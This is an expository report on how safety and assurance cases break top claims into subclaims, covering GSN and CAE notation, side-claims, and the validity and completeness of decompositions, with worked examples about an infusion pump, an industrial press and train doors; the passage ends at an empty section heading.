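# Informal Safety Arguments and the Approval of Faulty Claim Decompositions

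## How a safety case breaks a claim into smaller claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railway signalling, weapons and medical devices, and regulators and customers read them before deciding whether to accept those systems. "Assurance case" is the wider term and also covers properties such as security. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network for engineers in this field, defines an assurance case in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) as a "reasoned and compelling argument", based on evidence, that a system will do what it is meant to do in a particular application and environment. The argument covers only that application and environment, so a case for a pump on a hospital ward does not cover the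 same pump in a moving ambulance.

Before safety cases, the state mostly told companies which precautions to take. When 204 miners suffocated at Hartley Colliery in 1862 because a broken engine beam had blocked the only shaft, Britain passed a law requiring every seam to have at least two outlets. Such rules guard against the kinds of accidents that have already happened. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces how British practice moved away from them. The nuclear industry began writing safety cases for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957. In 1972, a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the method open. After an explosion killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, a public inquiry recommended safety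 cases for the offshore industry. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade of their adoption, but we can't tell from this before-and-after comparison how much of the fall was due to the safety cases.

Early safety cases were narratives. In the late 1970s, British engineers considering an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system found no good way to fit the computers into such a narrative, so they began to demand an explicit argument for why the evidence met the goals. Authors still wrote that argument as continuous prose, which made it hard to find. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, whom Rushby quotes, reported in 1995 that they had "invariably" needed to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the argument in them. During the 1990s, engineers settled on the present form, a hierarchy of claims with the evidence at the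 bottom.

### Who writes it, who reviews it and what depends on it

The organisation responsible for a system writes and owns its safety case, according to *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which calls this organisation the dutyholder. ONR's inspectors then assess the case to support regulatory decisions, according to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. Companies and customers also review safety cases. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) lists acceptance within the company and by a customer alongside approval by a regulator, and adds that the case should inform later decisions, such as whether to change or retire the system.

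In some industries, companies may not begin work until a regulator has accepted their safety case. An Australian operator may not construct, install, operate, modify or decommission an offshore facility without a safety case in force for that stage. In Great Britain, the Health and Safety Executive must accept a gas transporter's safety case before the company can convey gas. The European standard for railway signalling requires a six-part safety case, and the international standard on the functional safety of road vehicles also requires a safety case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps since 2014 but does not legally require them. FDA uses the manufacturer's safety case to judge whether a new pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market. Researchers have also begun to draft safety cases for AI models.

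Reviewers work mainly from the written safety case. SCSC notes that they usually know less about the system than the person who wrote the case, and that authors easily skip steps of reasoning that seem obvious to them.

### From the top claim down to the evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The top claim is what the whole case has to establish. SCSC warns against making it too low-level, for instance by choosing "Interlocks fitted to machinery" when the case is meant to show that the risk from a certain hazard has gone down. An author who starts with the interlocks never has to explain why they were enough.

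Top claims tend to be too broad to test. In one of SCSC's examples, which Rushby examines at length, the top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. No single measurement could settle that, so the author decomposes the claim into smaller ones, called subclaims. The first two are that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards, and that they developed the software with a rigour appropriate to the hazards involved. The subclaim about hazards is still broad, so the author divides it into one subclaim for each of three hazards. These are that the first hazard no longer exists, that the second has a probability below one in a million per year, and that the third has a probability below one in a thousand per year. They are specific enough for engineers to work on. For the two probabilities, the author cites a fault tree analysis, which traces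 a failure back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

Dividing a claim by hazard is only one option. Rushby lists others from engineering practice, including division by the system's components, functions, environment, operating modes and life-cycle phases. An author might argue separately that an aircraft system is safe on the ground, in the air and in transition between the two. An author can also divide the property itself, for example by splitting security into confidentiality, integrity and availability.

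However a claim is divided, the argument needs a side-claim, which is a statement of why the subclaims are enough to establish the parent claim. (Rushby's 2015 term is "side-warrant".) Rushby gives the example of a system that must respond within 10 milliseconds, supported by three subclaims: the first subsystem takes at most 3 milliseconds, the second at most 4 and the third at most 2. These times add up to 9 milliseconds, but the total response time also depends on how the subsystems work together. If they run one after another, the mechanism that joins them must take no more than the remaining millisecond, and a side-claim would state this. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a typical side-claim is that the subclaims divide up the whole of the parent claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a side-claim to state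 that a list of risks is comprehensive.

A side-claim may be false, so it needs support just as a subclaim does. For example, the FDA recommends that pump manufacturers argue separately that their hazard analysis is complete, as well as that they have dealt with each hazard in it.

Evidence is at the bottom of the hierarchy, and FDA's list of it includes observed facts, analyses, test data and expert opinion. Evidence is rarely the same as the claim an author wants to make, so Bloomfield and Rushby divide the last part of the argument into two steps. In the lower step, the author states what the evidence is, for example that tests exercised the software to a certain coverage level and found no faults. The author then states in the upper step what this evidence means, for example that the program contains no unreachable code.

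Bloomfield and Rushby identify five kinds of step. An author can split a claim into several smaller ones (decomposition), cite evidence, make a vague claim precise (replacing "safe" with a maximum failure rate, for example), apply a claim about one thing to another that is sufficiently similar, or calculate one claim from others.

### Two ways of drawing the argument

Most safety case diagrams follow one of two conventions. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and the London firm Adelard developed Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE). The parts of the two conventions correspond closely but have different names.

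| Part of the argument | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or subclaim | Goal, a rectangle | Claim, usually an ellipse |
| Description of the step from claim to subclaims | Strategy, a parallelogram | Argument, usually a rounded box |
| Side-claim | No symbol of its own; often an assumption or a justification, ovals marked A and J | Side-claim, attached to the argument |
| Evidence | Solution, a circle | Evidence, a rectangle |

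Arrows in GSN point down, from a goal to whatever supports it, while arrows in CAE point up. Rushby sees a more substantial difference in emphasis. CAE users focus more on justifying each step, often at some length, while GSN users focus more on the overall structure, so that a reader can understand the main argument from the diagram.

Because GSN has no symbol for side-claims, nearly the same sentence can appear in a diagram with or without an argument beneath it, depending on the shape the author chose. In one of the standard's diagrams, "All credible hazards have been identified" is an assumption, which SCSC defines as a statement that the author intentionally leaves unsubstantiated. In another, "All relevant hazards are identified" is a goal, which the author must support.

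Authors may also leave the reasoning out of the diagram. In GSN a goal can connect directly to its subgoals without a strategy, and SCSC advises that a reader should be able to delete every strategy without changing the logic. Rushby objects that different readers may then assume different reasons for the same step. He regards CAE as stricter on this point, but Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* also lets an author omit the argument element when the approach is straightforward or the intended audience understands it well.

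Both notations have ordinary sentences inside the boxes. SCSC's grammatical rule for a goal is that it must be one statement made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. One of Adelard's sample claims is "All identified hazards are adequately managed in the hazard log". An author who draws two subgoals under a goal asserts that if both subgoals are true, so is the goal. Drawing them this way does not make the assertion correct, and SCSC says plainly that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. Software can detect some structural defects, such as a claim that supports itself or has nothing beneath it, but Rushby found that ASCE, Adelard's widely used editor for both notations, did not seem to interpret the content of the arguments people drew in it.

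### An example: the infusion pump

The example from here on is a short, invented fragment of a manufacturer's safety case for a hospital infusion pump. An infusion pump delivers fluid, usually a drug, into a patient at a controlled rate. Too much of a strong painkiller can stop a patient's breathing, and FDA includes over-delivery among the hazards that a pump's safety case should address. In the fragment below, the prescription sets a continuous infusion in millilitres per hour, so "dose" means the amount of drug that reaches the patient each hour.

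- Claim: The pump never gives the patient more than the prescribed dose.
  - Subclaim: The motor never runs faster than the set rate.
    - Evidence: bench tests of motor speed at every setting, and an analysis of the circuit that limits the speed.
  - Subclaim: The set rate never exceeds the prescription.
    - Evidence: test records for the software that compares each entry on the keypad with the patient's electronic prescription and refuses any higher figure.

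In GSN, this would be three rectangles, with the claim at the top and circles for the evidence at the bottom. The author has included no strategy or side-claim because the step seems to explain itself. If the doctor prescribes 5 millilitres per hour, the nurse cannot set the pump to more than 5, and the motor cannot run faster than the nurse has set it. The two subclaims fit together like a pair of inequalities, where the motor's speed is at most the setting and the setting is at most the prescription. Each sentence is short and names something an engineer can test. A reviewer with forty such fragments to read by the end of the week would probably go straight to the test records.

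### The reviewer's two questions

A reviewer reading the test records would check whether the evidence supports the lowest claims. Did the engineers test the version of the pump that the company means to sell? Did they test the whole range of settings, with instruments accurate enough to detect a small excess? If the answer to either question were no, one of the subclaims would be in doubt.

The reviewer also has to ask whether the subclaims are enough to establish the top claim. To do this, the reviewer assumes that both subclaims are true, so that the motor never runs faster than its setting and the setting never exceeds the prescription, and asks whether the patient could still receive too much. Neither the test records nor further tests of the motor's speed would help here, because the reviewer has already assumed everything they could show.

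SCSC's procedure for reviewing an argument separates judging the reasoning from auditing the evidence. Reviewers first make sure that they understand the argument, that its structure is in order and that the author has expressed it fully. They then criticise it, asking whether the premises together are strong enough to support the conclusion. They audit the evidence afterwards, checking that the cited items exist and support the claims. Rushby would build the same separation into the case itself by having each step rest either on evidence alone or on subclaims alone. Reviewers could then weigh the evidence at the bottom as they would any observation of the world, and judge the steps above it as logic.

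A manufacturer can do well on one question and badly on the other. It can have excellent test data for subclaims that together do not establish the larger claim. The rest of this report is about whether the subclaims, if true, are enough to establish the larger claim.

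## What "informal" means and why it might lead to unsafe approvals

Researchers describe most safety cases as informal, but the word can mean several things. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), separates three ways an argument can be formal: it can follow a specified syntax, use symbols instead of natural language, or be deductive instead of inductive. An argument can have one of these properties without the others.

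GSN has a syntax, which is a set of rules about which parts may connect to which. Under SCSC's standard, a goal may rest on other goals, on a strategy or on a solution, and a strategy may rest only on goals. No goal may support itself, even through a chain of other goals. Apart from grammar, these rules place almost no limits on the text inside the boxes. SCSC's extreme example of an irrelevant premise is that "the System is safe" because "the sky is blue". An author could draw this in GSN as one goal beneath another without breaking the rules.

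Even an argument written in symbols depends on natural language somewhere. In one of Graydon's examples, an engineer claims that an aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it down after landing, are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground. The engineer could also write this as `¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en`, where `¬` means "not" and `⇒` means "implies", but someone first has to explain in ordinary words what `on_grnd` and `threv_en` stand for.

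In a deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal. This argument is deductive even though it has no symbols or diagram. In an inductive argument, the premises make the conclusion likely, but new evidence could still show it to be false. Graydon thinks most safety arguments contain something like the following: the engineers identified hazards adequately, and they manage all identified hazards acceptably, therefore they manage all hazards acceptably. An accident involving an unidentified hazard would refute the conclusion, even if both premises were true. Changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified" would make the argument deductive, but a search for hazards can only show that this premise is likely. Engineers disagree about whether the change is worth making.

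Writing an argument in symbols does not make it deductive. Another of Graydon's examples is `code_reviewed ∧ unit_tests_passed ⇒ meets_deadlines`, where `∧` means "and". A program can pass its code review and unit tests and still run too slowly to meet its deadlines. A deductive argument can also be written in natural language. In Assurance 2.0, the method that Rushby (2024) developed with Bloomfield, authors write claims in natural language, but the subclaims and the side-claim together should guarantee the parent claim.

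Graydon counts GSN and CAE diagrams as informal, along with prose and tables, even though both notations have a syntax. In all of them, a person has to read the sentences and judge whether the conclusion follows, and this is the kind of informality that matters for checking a decomposition. Informality is also useful because managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors all use safety cases, and many of them never learned symbolic logic. In *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases*, Murphy, Chechik and colleagues (2021) want to verify parts of safety cases by computer, but they consider it neither realistic nor desirable to formalise a whole one.

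### Vague wording, missing structure and weak evidence

Informality is easy to confuse with vague wording, unclear structure or weak evidence. The infusion pump fragment is informal, but its wording is fairly exact, since the prescription gives the dose in millilitres per hour. It is also clear which subclaims belong to which claim, and the test records may be excellent. A reviewer would still have to work out from a few English sentences whether the subclaims are enough to establish the claim.

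Vagueness is a fault in the wording. SCSC gives the example of "software", which could mean one application, a whole embedded system or computer programs in general. At the top of a diagram, an author might make a claim about all the software, then argue further down only about the application software, leaving out the operating system. Defining "software", even in plain English, would help. Translating the argument into symbols might not, because an author can define a symbol as vaguely as a word.

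Early narrative safety cases were hard to follow because they lacked structure. SCSC compares finding the argument in a badly presented case to "industrial archaeology". Diagrams help, but authors can still leave out steps. In one of SCSC's examples, the claim that an industrial press is acceptably safe to operate rests directly on the statement that a safety cage surrounds its motor, clutch and drive belts. SCSC adds the missing steps: a strategy of going through all identified operating hazards, and a goal about one of them, that an operator's hands could get trapped in the drive machinery. Readers can now see what the cage is for, but the argument is as informal as before, and they still have to judge whether the press has other hazards.

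A completely formal argument can rest on weak evidence. For example, an engineer might see a program's task finish within a certain time in a few unit tests, then use as a premise in a proof that it always will. That premise could be false even if the proof's logic is flawless.

One safety case can have several of these faults. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers' safety cases began to receive the same kind of scrutiny. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists both inadequately defined terms and missing side-claims in a case that used CAE.

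### Whether a GSN diagram is an argument at all

Cassano, Maibaum and Grigorova (2021) argue in *Towards Making Safety Case Arguments Explicit, Precise, and Well Founded* that GSN diagrams are not arguments in the logician's usual sense. In their view, a diagram shows how someone has split a goal into smaller goals, but an argument would also have to show that the large goal follows from the smaller ones.

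They illustrate the difference with a train. The goal is that if the train is ready to depart, it eventually departs. It has three subgoals:

- If the train is ready and the signal turns green, the train eventually departs.
- If the train is ready, the signal eventually turns green.
- If the train is ready, it stays ready at least until it departs.

A GSN diagram would place these three boxes under the goal, and a logician would also derive the goal from them. Suppose the train is ready. At some point the signal turns green. Either the train has already left by then or it is still ready, and a ready train with a green signal eventually departs. So in both cases the train departs. Writing out the derivation shows where each subgoal is needed. Without the subgoal that the train stays ready, the derivation would fail, because the train might break down while it waits for the signal.

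Cassano and colleagues do not think engineers could fix this by translating safety cases into standard first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". Safety cases rely on expert opinion and on generalising from tests, and first-order logic does not justify either kind of inference. Their conclusions must also remain open to revision. Cassano and colleagues sketch a special logic for safety arguments but leave its rules of inference to future work.

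The GSN standard contains a reply to the objection, since an author who draws subgoals under a goal is already asserting that they establish it. SCSC defines an argument as a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim, and a GSN diagram meets that definition. This seems enough to call the diagram an argument, and a faulty one if the assertion is wrong. If it weren't an argument, it would be odd to speak of fallacies in GSN. But Cassano and colleagues are right that the diagram need not contain a derivation. A strategy box might read "argument over all three conditions" without explaining why three are enough, so a reviewer has to reconstruct the reasons.

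### The argument from informal steps to unsafe systems

Torin Viger, Rick Salay, Gehan Selim and Marsha Chechik make the case against leaving things this way in *Just Enough Formality in Assurance Argument Structures* (2020). They argue that because safety cases are informal, it is difficult to check whether decompositions are valid and whether any subclaims are missing, and that this "may lead to the approval of fallacious safety arguments" and so to the deployment of unsafe systems. Their remedy is a set of templates for common kinds of decomposition, with proofs of the conditions under which each one is deductive. The reasoning that motivates it has five steps:

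1. Authors write decompositions informally.
2. It is therefore hard to check whether these decompositions are valid and complete.
3. Some decompositions in real safety cases are faulty.
4. Reviewers approve some of the faulty ones.
5. Some of the systems approved in this way are unsafe.

Authors very likely do write safety arguments informally, since both common notations use natural language. Anyone can check this by reading a sample of real safety cases. A more useful survey would also record how many decompositions come with a side-claim, and how many of those side-claims have any support.

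The second step is much harder to establish because of the word "therefore". A reviewer may struggle to tell whether a list of hazards is complete, either because the argument is in English or because nobody knows every way the machine can fail. A formal notation might help with the first difficulty, but it would not reveal an unknown hazard. To separate the two, researchers could remove some necessary subclaims from a set of decompositions, then give the results to some reviewers in words and to others in a formal version. If the reviewers with the formal version found more of the gaps, that would be evidence that informality makes checking harder. Graydon surveyed twenty papers on formalising such arguments and found no substantial evidence of a benefit. He proposes related experiments that would count the errors volunteers miss when they review arguments, and test how well people from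 different professions understand formal and informal versions of the same argument.

To show that real decompositions are faulty, experts would have to examine safety cases from actual projects. They would need to look for faults in the decompositions specifically, since a case with poor test data may still have sound decompositions. They would also have to say how they chose the cases, because a few notorious ones can show that faults occur but not how common they are. Murphy and colleagues, from the same University of Toronto group as Viger and Chechik, cite a 2006 study by William Greenwell and colleagues when they state that fallacious reasoning exists in real cases.

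Evidence that reviewers approve faulty decompositions has to come from the version of the argument that the reviewer accepted. A fault in a draft is not enough. SCSC recommends reviewing an argument at several points during a project so that people can find problems early, and if a reviewer catches a fault and the author corrects it, the review has worked. It would also help to know whether the reviewer noticed the fault. An inspector who saw a missing subclaim but knew from experience that the company had dealt with the hazard might approve the case anyway, and clearer notation would not have changed that decision. Murphy and colleagues cite Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* on the unreliability of manual review.

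### Faulty arguments and unsafe systems

The last step is about the system itself, and a faulty argument for a system does not make the system unsafe. Suppose the press from SCSC's example has only two serious hazards: an operator's hands could get caught in the drive machinery or under the press as it closes. The table shows four invented versions of the press and its safety case.

| | The press is safe | The press is unsafe |
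|---|---|---|
| **The decomposition is valid** | The case covers both hazards, and the guards against both work. | The case covers both hazards, but the cage around the drive machinery has a gap wide enough for a hand. |
| **The decomposition is faulty** | The case covers only the drive machinery. The manufacturer also fitted a working guard where the press closes, but the author left it out. | The case covers only the drive machinery, and nothing keeps hands out of the press as it closes. |

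Both unsafe presses could have a safety case that looks good. If the cage has a gap, the subclaim about the drive machinery is false, and someone has to inspect the cage to find this out, because better logic would not reveal it. In the second case, the closing press has no guard. An inspector could find the cage in perfect order and every cited document accurate, and still approve a dangerous machine. Viger and colleagues are worried about the second case.

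The safe press with the faulty case is also a problem, although nobody gets hurt. The regulator has approved the press without being given a good reason, and a later owner who reads the case might remove the second guard because the case doesn't mention it. Correcting the case would require only another subclaim and some evidence about the existing guard. For the unguarded press, nothing would support the same subclaim, so the manufacturer would have to change the machine.

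The number of faulty arguments can be much larger than the number of unsafe systems. In a made-up example, a regulator receives 1,000 safety cases, and 200 of them have a serious gap in a decomposition. Reviewers approve 100 of those, and in 5 of the approved cases the gap conceals an uncontrolled hazard. One case in five is then faulty, but only one in 200 leads to the approval of an unsafe system because of the gap. Real figures would matter a great deal in deciding how much to spend on better arguments, but a single well-documented example is enough to show that such approvals happen.

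An accident after an approval is such an example only if an investigator can trace it to a hazard that the approved decomposition left out, and a reviewer who noticed the omission would have refused approval or demanded a change. If someone gets hurt through the gap in the cage, the fault was in the evidence. Accident records will also miss some unsafe systems, because a press with no guard can run for years without injuring anyone.

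## When a decomposition is valid and when it is complete

A decomposition is valid if the claim cannot be false when the side-claim and all the subclaims are true. If S₁ to Sₙ are the subclaims, W is the side-claim and C is the claim, the condition is:

`S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ ∧ W ⇒ C`

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give this formula and note that the side-claim is logically no different from the other subclaims. A valid decomposition can still have a false subclaim or side-claim, and the argument is sound only if they are all true. (Bloomfield and Rushby use "logically valid" for something weaker, an argument whose steps join up, so that the claim one step establishes is exactly the claim the next step uses.)

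The formula has to hold in every possible situation, including ones that never arise. When a system happens to be safe, the statement "if the sky is blue, the system is safe" is true under the usual logical meaning of `⇒`, which only rules out a true first half with a false second half. But the blue sky is no reason to trust the system, because the sky could also be blue above a system with failed brakes. The safety case's stated application and environment limit which situations count. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) reports that the international standard ISO/IEC 15026 defines an inference as deriving a claim from subclaims "under a specified context". For a pump on a hospital ward, the possible situations include a nurse disconnecting a tube in a hurry, but not the pump lying at the bottom of a lake.

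To test a step, a reviewer tries to describe a situation in which the side-claim and every subclaim are true but the claim is false. It helps to start from the harm and work backwards, because the subclaims direct attention to what the author already thought of. One coherent description shows that the step is invalid. Failing to find one is less conclusive, since the reviewer may have overlooked something. A derivation like the one for the train in the previous section would show that the step is valid.

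### The fault in the infusion pump argument

The infusion pump fragment fails this test. Its claim is that the pump never gives the patient more than the prescribed dose. Its subclaims are that the motor never runs faster than the set rate and that the set rate never exceeds the prescription.

In this pump, a bag of fluid hangs above the patient, and a flexible tube runs from the bag through the pump's mechanism, where the motor squeezes the fluid along. Suppose a nurse takes the tube out of the mechanism to help the patient change gowns and forgets to close it first. Gravity then makes the fluid run freely into the patient. The patient gets an overdose even though both subclaims are true: the motor has stopped, so it is not running faster than the set rate, and the set rate is still what the doctor prescribed.

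Let `p` be the prescribed rate, `s` the set rate, `m` the rate at which the motor pushes fluid and `f` the rate at which fluid reaches the patient, all in millilitres per hour. The subclaims `m ≤ s` and `s ≤ p` together imply `m ≤ p`. But the claim is `f ≤ p`, and the subclaims cannot limit `f` because it appears in neither of them. With the tube out of the mechanism, we might have `p = 5`, `s = 5`, `m = 0` and `f = 300`, which satisfy both subclaims but not the claim.

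The missing subclaim is that no fluid flows into the patient by gravity. If `g` is the rate of that flow, the subclaim is `g = 0`. To support it, the manufacturer could fit a clamp that shuts the tube whenever someone takes it out of the mechanism, and test the clamp. To connect the three subclaims to the patient, the author also needs a side-claim that only the motor and gravity move fluid through the tube, so `f = m + g`. The claim about the flow now follows, because `f = m + 0 ≤ s ≤ p`.

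Writing out the side-claim exposes another gap, because the dose is an amount of drug while all these rates measure fluid. If the pharmacy has made up the bag at twice the prescribed strength, 5 millilitres per hour will deliver twice the prescribed dose. The side-claim must therefore add that the drug in the bag is no stronger than the prescription assumes. The manufacturer cannot test this on a bench, and might have to require the hospital to ensure it as a condition of using the pump.

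Rushby treats the gap in any such step as a missing statement that would repair the step. He notes that an author could instead weaken the claim and leave the subclaims unchanged. For the pump, the weaker claim would be that the patient gets no more than the prescribed dose unless fluid flows by gravity or the drug in the bag is too concentrated. This claim doesn't overstate the pump's safety, but a hospital would want to know how often either happens.

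### What each kind of decomposition needs

In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived a set of standard argument steps by analysing the structures of real cases. Adelard built on this work in its long list of ways to decompose a claim, most of which require one of three conditions to hold.

| What the author divides | Subclaims | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A domain D, such as places, operating modes or hazards, into parts D₁ to Dₙ | Everything in D₁ has property P, and so on up to Dₙ | `D ⊆ D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ` (the parts cover the whole domain) |
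| A property P into properties P₁ to Pₙ | The system x has each of P₁ to Pₙ | `P₁(x) ∧ … ∧ Pₙ(x) ⇒ P(x)` |
| A system x into components k₁ to kₙ | Each component has its own property, P₁ to Pₙ | `P₁(k₁) ∧ … ∧ Pₙ(kₙ) ∧ I ⇒ P(x)`, where I is a true statement about how the components interact |

*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that, when a claim that everything in a domain has some property is split into subclaims about parts of the domain, the decomposition is valid if the parts cover the domain. Each element belongs to at least one part, and the subclaim for that part establishes that the element has the property. The parts may overlap or extend beyond the domain, which makes extra work but does not affect the logic.

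Suppose the author divides the subclaim about the pump's motor into two: the motor never runs too fast on mains power, and it never runs too fast on the battery. These subclaims may not cover the fraction of a second after someone unplugs the pump, when it is switching from mains to battery and a voltage surge could speed up the motor.

*PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, gives the condition backwards, as `D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ ⊆ D`, which requires the parts to lie inside the domain but not to cover it. An author who followed this version could argue that an aircraft system is safe everywhere by showing that it is safe on the ground.

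Hazards need extra care because they can occur together. SCSC's control system example covers three hazards separately. Rushby labelled this step deductive when he wrote the example out, then pointed out the label was wrong because the step assumes the hazards are independent and ignores their combinations. For example, a pump might sound an alarm for an air bubble in the tube and another for a blocked tube. Each alarm may be adequate alone, but if the pump can display only one at a time, a nurse might clear the blockage, restart the pump and send the bubble into the patient. Three hazards have seven combinations, counting each hazard alone, and twenty have more than a million. No author will write a subclaim for every combination, so the side-claim has to explain why most of them need no separate treatment.

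Decomposing a property needs a different check, because the parts are now different statements about the same system. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a pump cannot start until a nurse has confirmed the dose. The subclaims are that the pump cannot unlock until a nurse has confirmed the dose, and that it cannot start until it has unlocked. Murphy and colleagues use a step of this form and show that it is valid. If the pump has started, it must have unlocked earlier, and a nurse must have confirmed the dose before that. But the property they define requires only that a confirmation came at some earlier time, so one confirmation on Monday would satisfy it for every later infusion that week. A hospital that wants a new confirmation for each infusion needs a stronger property, which these subclaims do not imply.

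An author can sometimes make the condition hold by definition. If "secure" means confidential, intact and available, then those three properties together imply security. The reviewer then has to check whether this definition covers what the customer cares about, which might include a record of who changed a setting.

Whether a claim about a system follows from claims about its components depends on the property. Rushby's examples are a program and an aeroplane. If no component of a program can produce a runtime error, an author may be able to conclude that the whole program cannot. But nobody can show that an aeroplane is safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Graydon explains that this kind of reasoning is fallacious only where the parts can interact in a way that affects the property. A pump's weight is the sum of the weights of its parts, however they interact,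 but interactions can affect its flow rate. For example, the keypad software might correctly send the number 5, meaning 5 millilitres per hour, to a motor controller that correctly delivers 5 millilitres per minute. The patient would then get sixty times the prescribed dose even though both components meet their specifications.

Engineers can also design a system to make the statement about interactions easier to support. Rushby describes architectures that separate components so that a fault in one cannot spread to another. Whoever writes the safety argument can then argue once that the separation works and assume, when arguing about each component, that its neighbours will not disturb it.

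### What a missing subclaim does to validity

A complete decomposition includes every subclaim needed to establish the claim. Leaving one out makes the step invalid unless the side-claim is that nothing is missing. Suppose the pump's manufacturer had kept the two original subclaims and added a side-claim that only the motor can move fluid into the patient and that the bag is no stronger than prescribed. The step would then be valid, because `f` could not exceed `m`. But the side-claim would be false, since gravity can also move the fluid, and the pump would be as dangerous as before. A reviewer who checked only whether the claim followed would now approve the step, and the fault would be found only if someone asked what supported the side-claim.

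An author can make any step valid by adding a side-claim. Even SCSC's inference from the blue sky becomes valid with the side-claim "if the sky is blue, the system is safe". So a reviewer who finds that a step is valid must then examine what made it valid. Rushby regards a step as utterly fallacious if nobody can imagine a missing statement that would repair it. If an author suspects a gap but cannot yet name it, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an unsupported subclaim marked "possibly missing". The author must later remove this subclaim or replace it with the real one.

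The same problem arises in Graydon's hazard argument from the previous section, which moves from managing all identified hazards to managing all hazards. Let H be the set of all hazards and L the set on the engineers' list. The second premise covers only the hazards in L, but the conclusion covers all of H. The argument therefore also needs `H ⊆ L`, which means that every hazard is on the list. The first premise, that the engineers identified hazards adequately, does not guarantee this.

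Changing the claim to "all hazards have been identified" adds the premise `H ⊆ L` and makes the argument valid, but the evidence is still the record of the same search. Graydon concludes that the change "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction".

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the search missed a hazard that nothing controls, and there is no other doubt about the argument. Before the change, the conclusion has a 5% chance of being false even if both premises are true. After the change, true premises guarantee the conclusion, but the first premise has a 5% chance of being false. A reader should be 95% confident in the conclusion either way. Rewriting the premise changes where a reviewer should look for the doubt, and engineers disagree about whether that is worth the effort, as the next section explains.

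### Closed and open lists

A claim that a list is complete is much easier to settle when the list is closed, meaning that the reviewer has something that fixes what belongs on it, such as a definition, a parts list or a mathematical model. Without that, the list is open, and the reviewer would have to know everything relevant about the world to be sure that nothing is missing.

In *PLACIDUS*, Murphy and colleagues wrote part of a safety case for a hypothetical family of infusion pumps, with six optional features and 36 permitted combinations of them. They claimed that after an alarm, a pump gives no dose until someone clears the alarm. They used software to search a model of the states a pump can be in and the ways it can move between them. The search returned every state in which an alarm is active, and they wrote one subclaim for each. Such a list of subclaims is complete if the search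 request describes alarm states correctly and the software returns every match. Both conditions are precise enough to check, in some cases by machine.

This list is complete only relative to the model. If a real pump has an alarm that the modellers left out, no search of the model will find it. Murphy and colleagues therefore require separate evidence that the model is right, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the search removed.

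A safety case can contain both kinds of list. In *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, Gleirscher and Carlan (2017) propose a reusable pattern for arguments about hazards and illustrate it with train doors. They start from four safety requirements: the doors stay locked while the train moves, the train cannot move until they are locked, the doors do not harm anyone in the doorway, and people can open them by hand in an emergency once the train has stopped. The argument covers two component failures and two dangerous events: a door that stays closed in an emergency and a train that departs with its doors open.

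The two events correspond to three of the four requirements, and neither is about a person in the doorway. One component failure, in which the controller calculates the wrong door position, may be relevant to that person, but the argument has no event for the harm itself. The omission endangers nobody because this is a simplified teaching example, but it shows that a reviewer who knows nothing about trains can quickly find a gap in a closed list by comparing the events with the requirements.

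Those four requirements may not cover everything that could go wrong with a train door. Gleirscher and Carlan say in a footnote that their two categories, single failures and dangerous events at the level of the whole system, cover "a large subclass" of identifiable and important hazards. In another footnote, they say they leave out common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several parts at once, for simplicity. This could matter for the train that departs with its doors open. One path to that event requires both an optical sensor and the additional infrared sensors to fail, and water in the door could disable them all, which makes this path more likely than if the sensors only failed independently. The footnotes disclose these limits, but an engineer who copied only the diagram could easily mistake the two categories for a full list.

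Rushby compares the problem to one in the philosophy of science. A metal bar grows longer in proportion to its rise in temperature, unless something rigid surrounds it, someone is hammering one end flat, and so on. Nobody can list every exception. In a safety case, the author can explain why the known exceptions do not apply and describe how the engineers searched for others, but an unknown one may remain.

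The reviewer has to judge the search that produced such a list, because reading the argument more carefully will not show that the list is complete. Graydon gives the example of a woman who opens her garage, sees no car and concludes that there is no car. Her reasoning is good because a car is large and a garage is small. Our confidence in her conclusion should depend on how adequate her search was. Engineers looking for hazards are searching a space without clear limits, and they do not know in advance what a hazard will look like. Bloomfield and Rushby would judge a hazard analysis by the track record of the method, the reasons for trusting it and the diligence of the people who applied it. They would give no credit for the number of hazards found.

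An author can always make a list complete by adding an entry for everything else. "Hazards on our list" and "all other hazards" together cover all hazards, but the second subclaim needs evidence about hazards nobody has thought of. Occasionally a design can provide that evidence. If the pump had a valve next to the patient that closed whenever the flow exceeded the prescription, the valve would limit `f` whatever the cause. The author would still have to show that the valve works, but would no longer need a complete list of the ways fluid can get past the motor.

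### How one word can hide a gap

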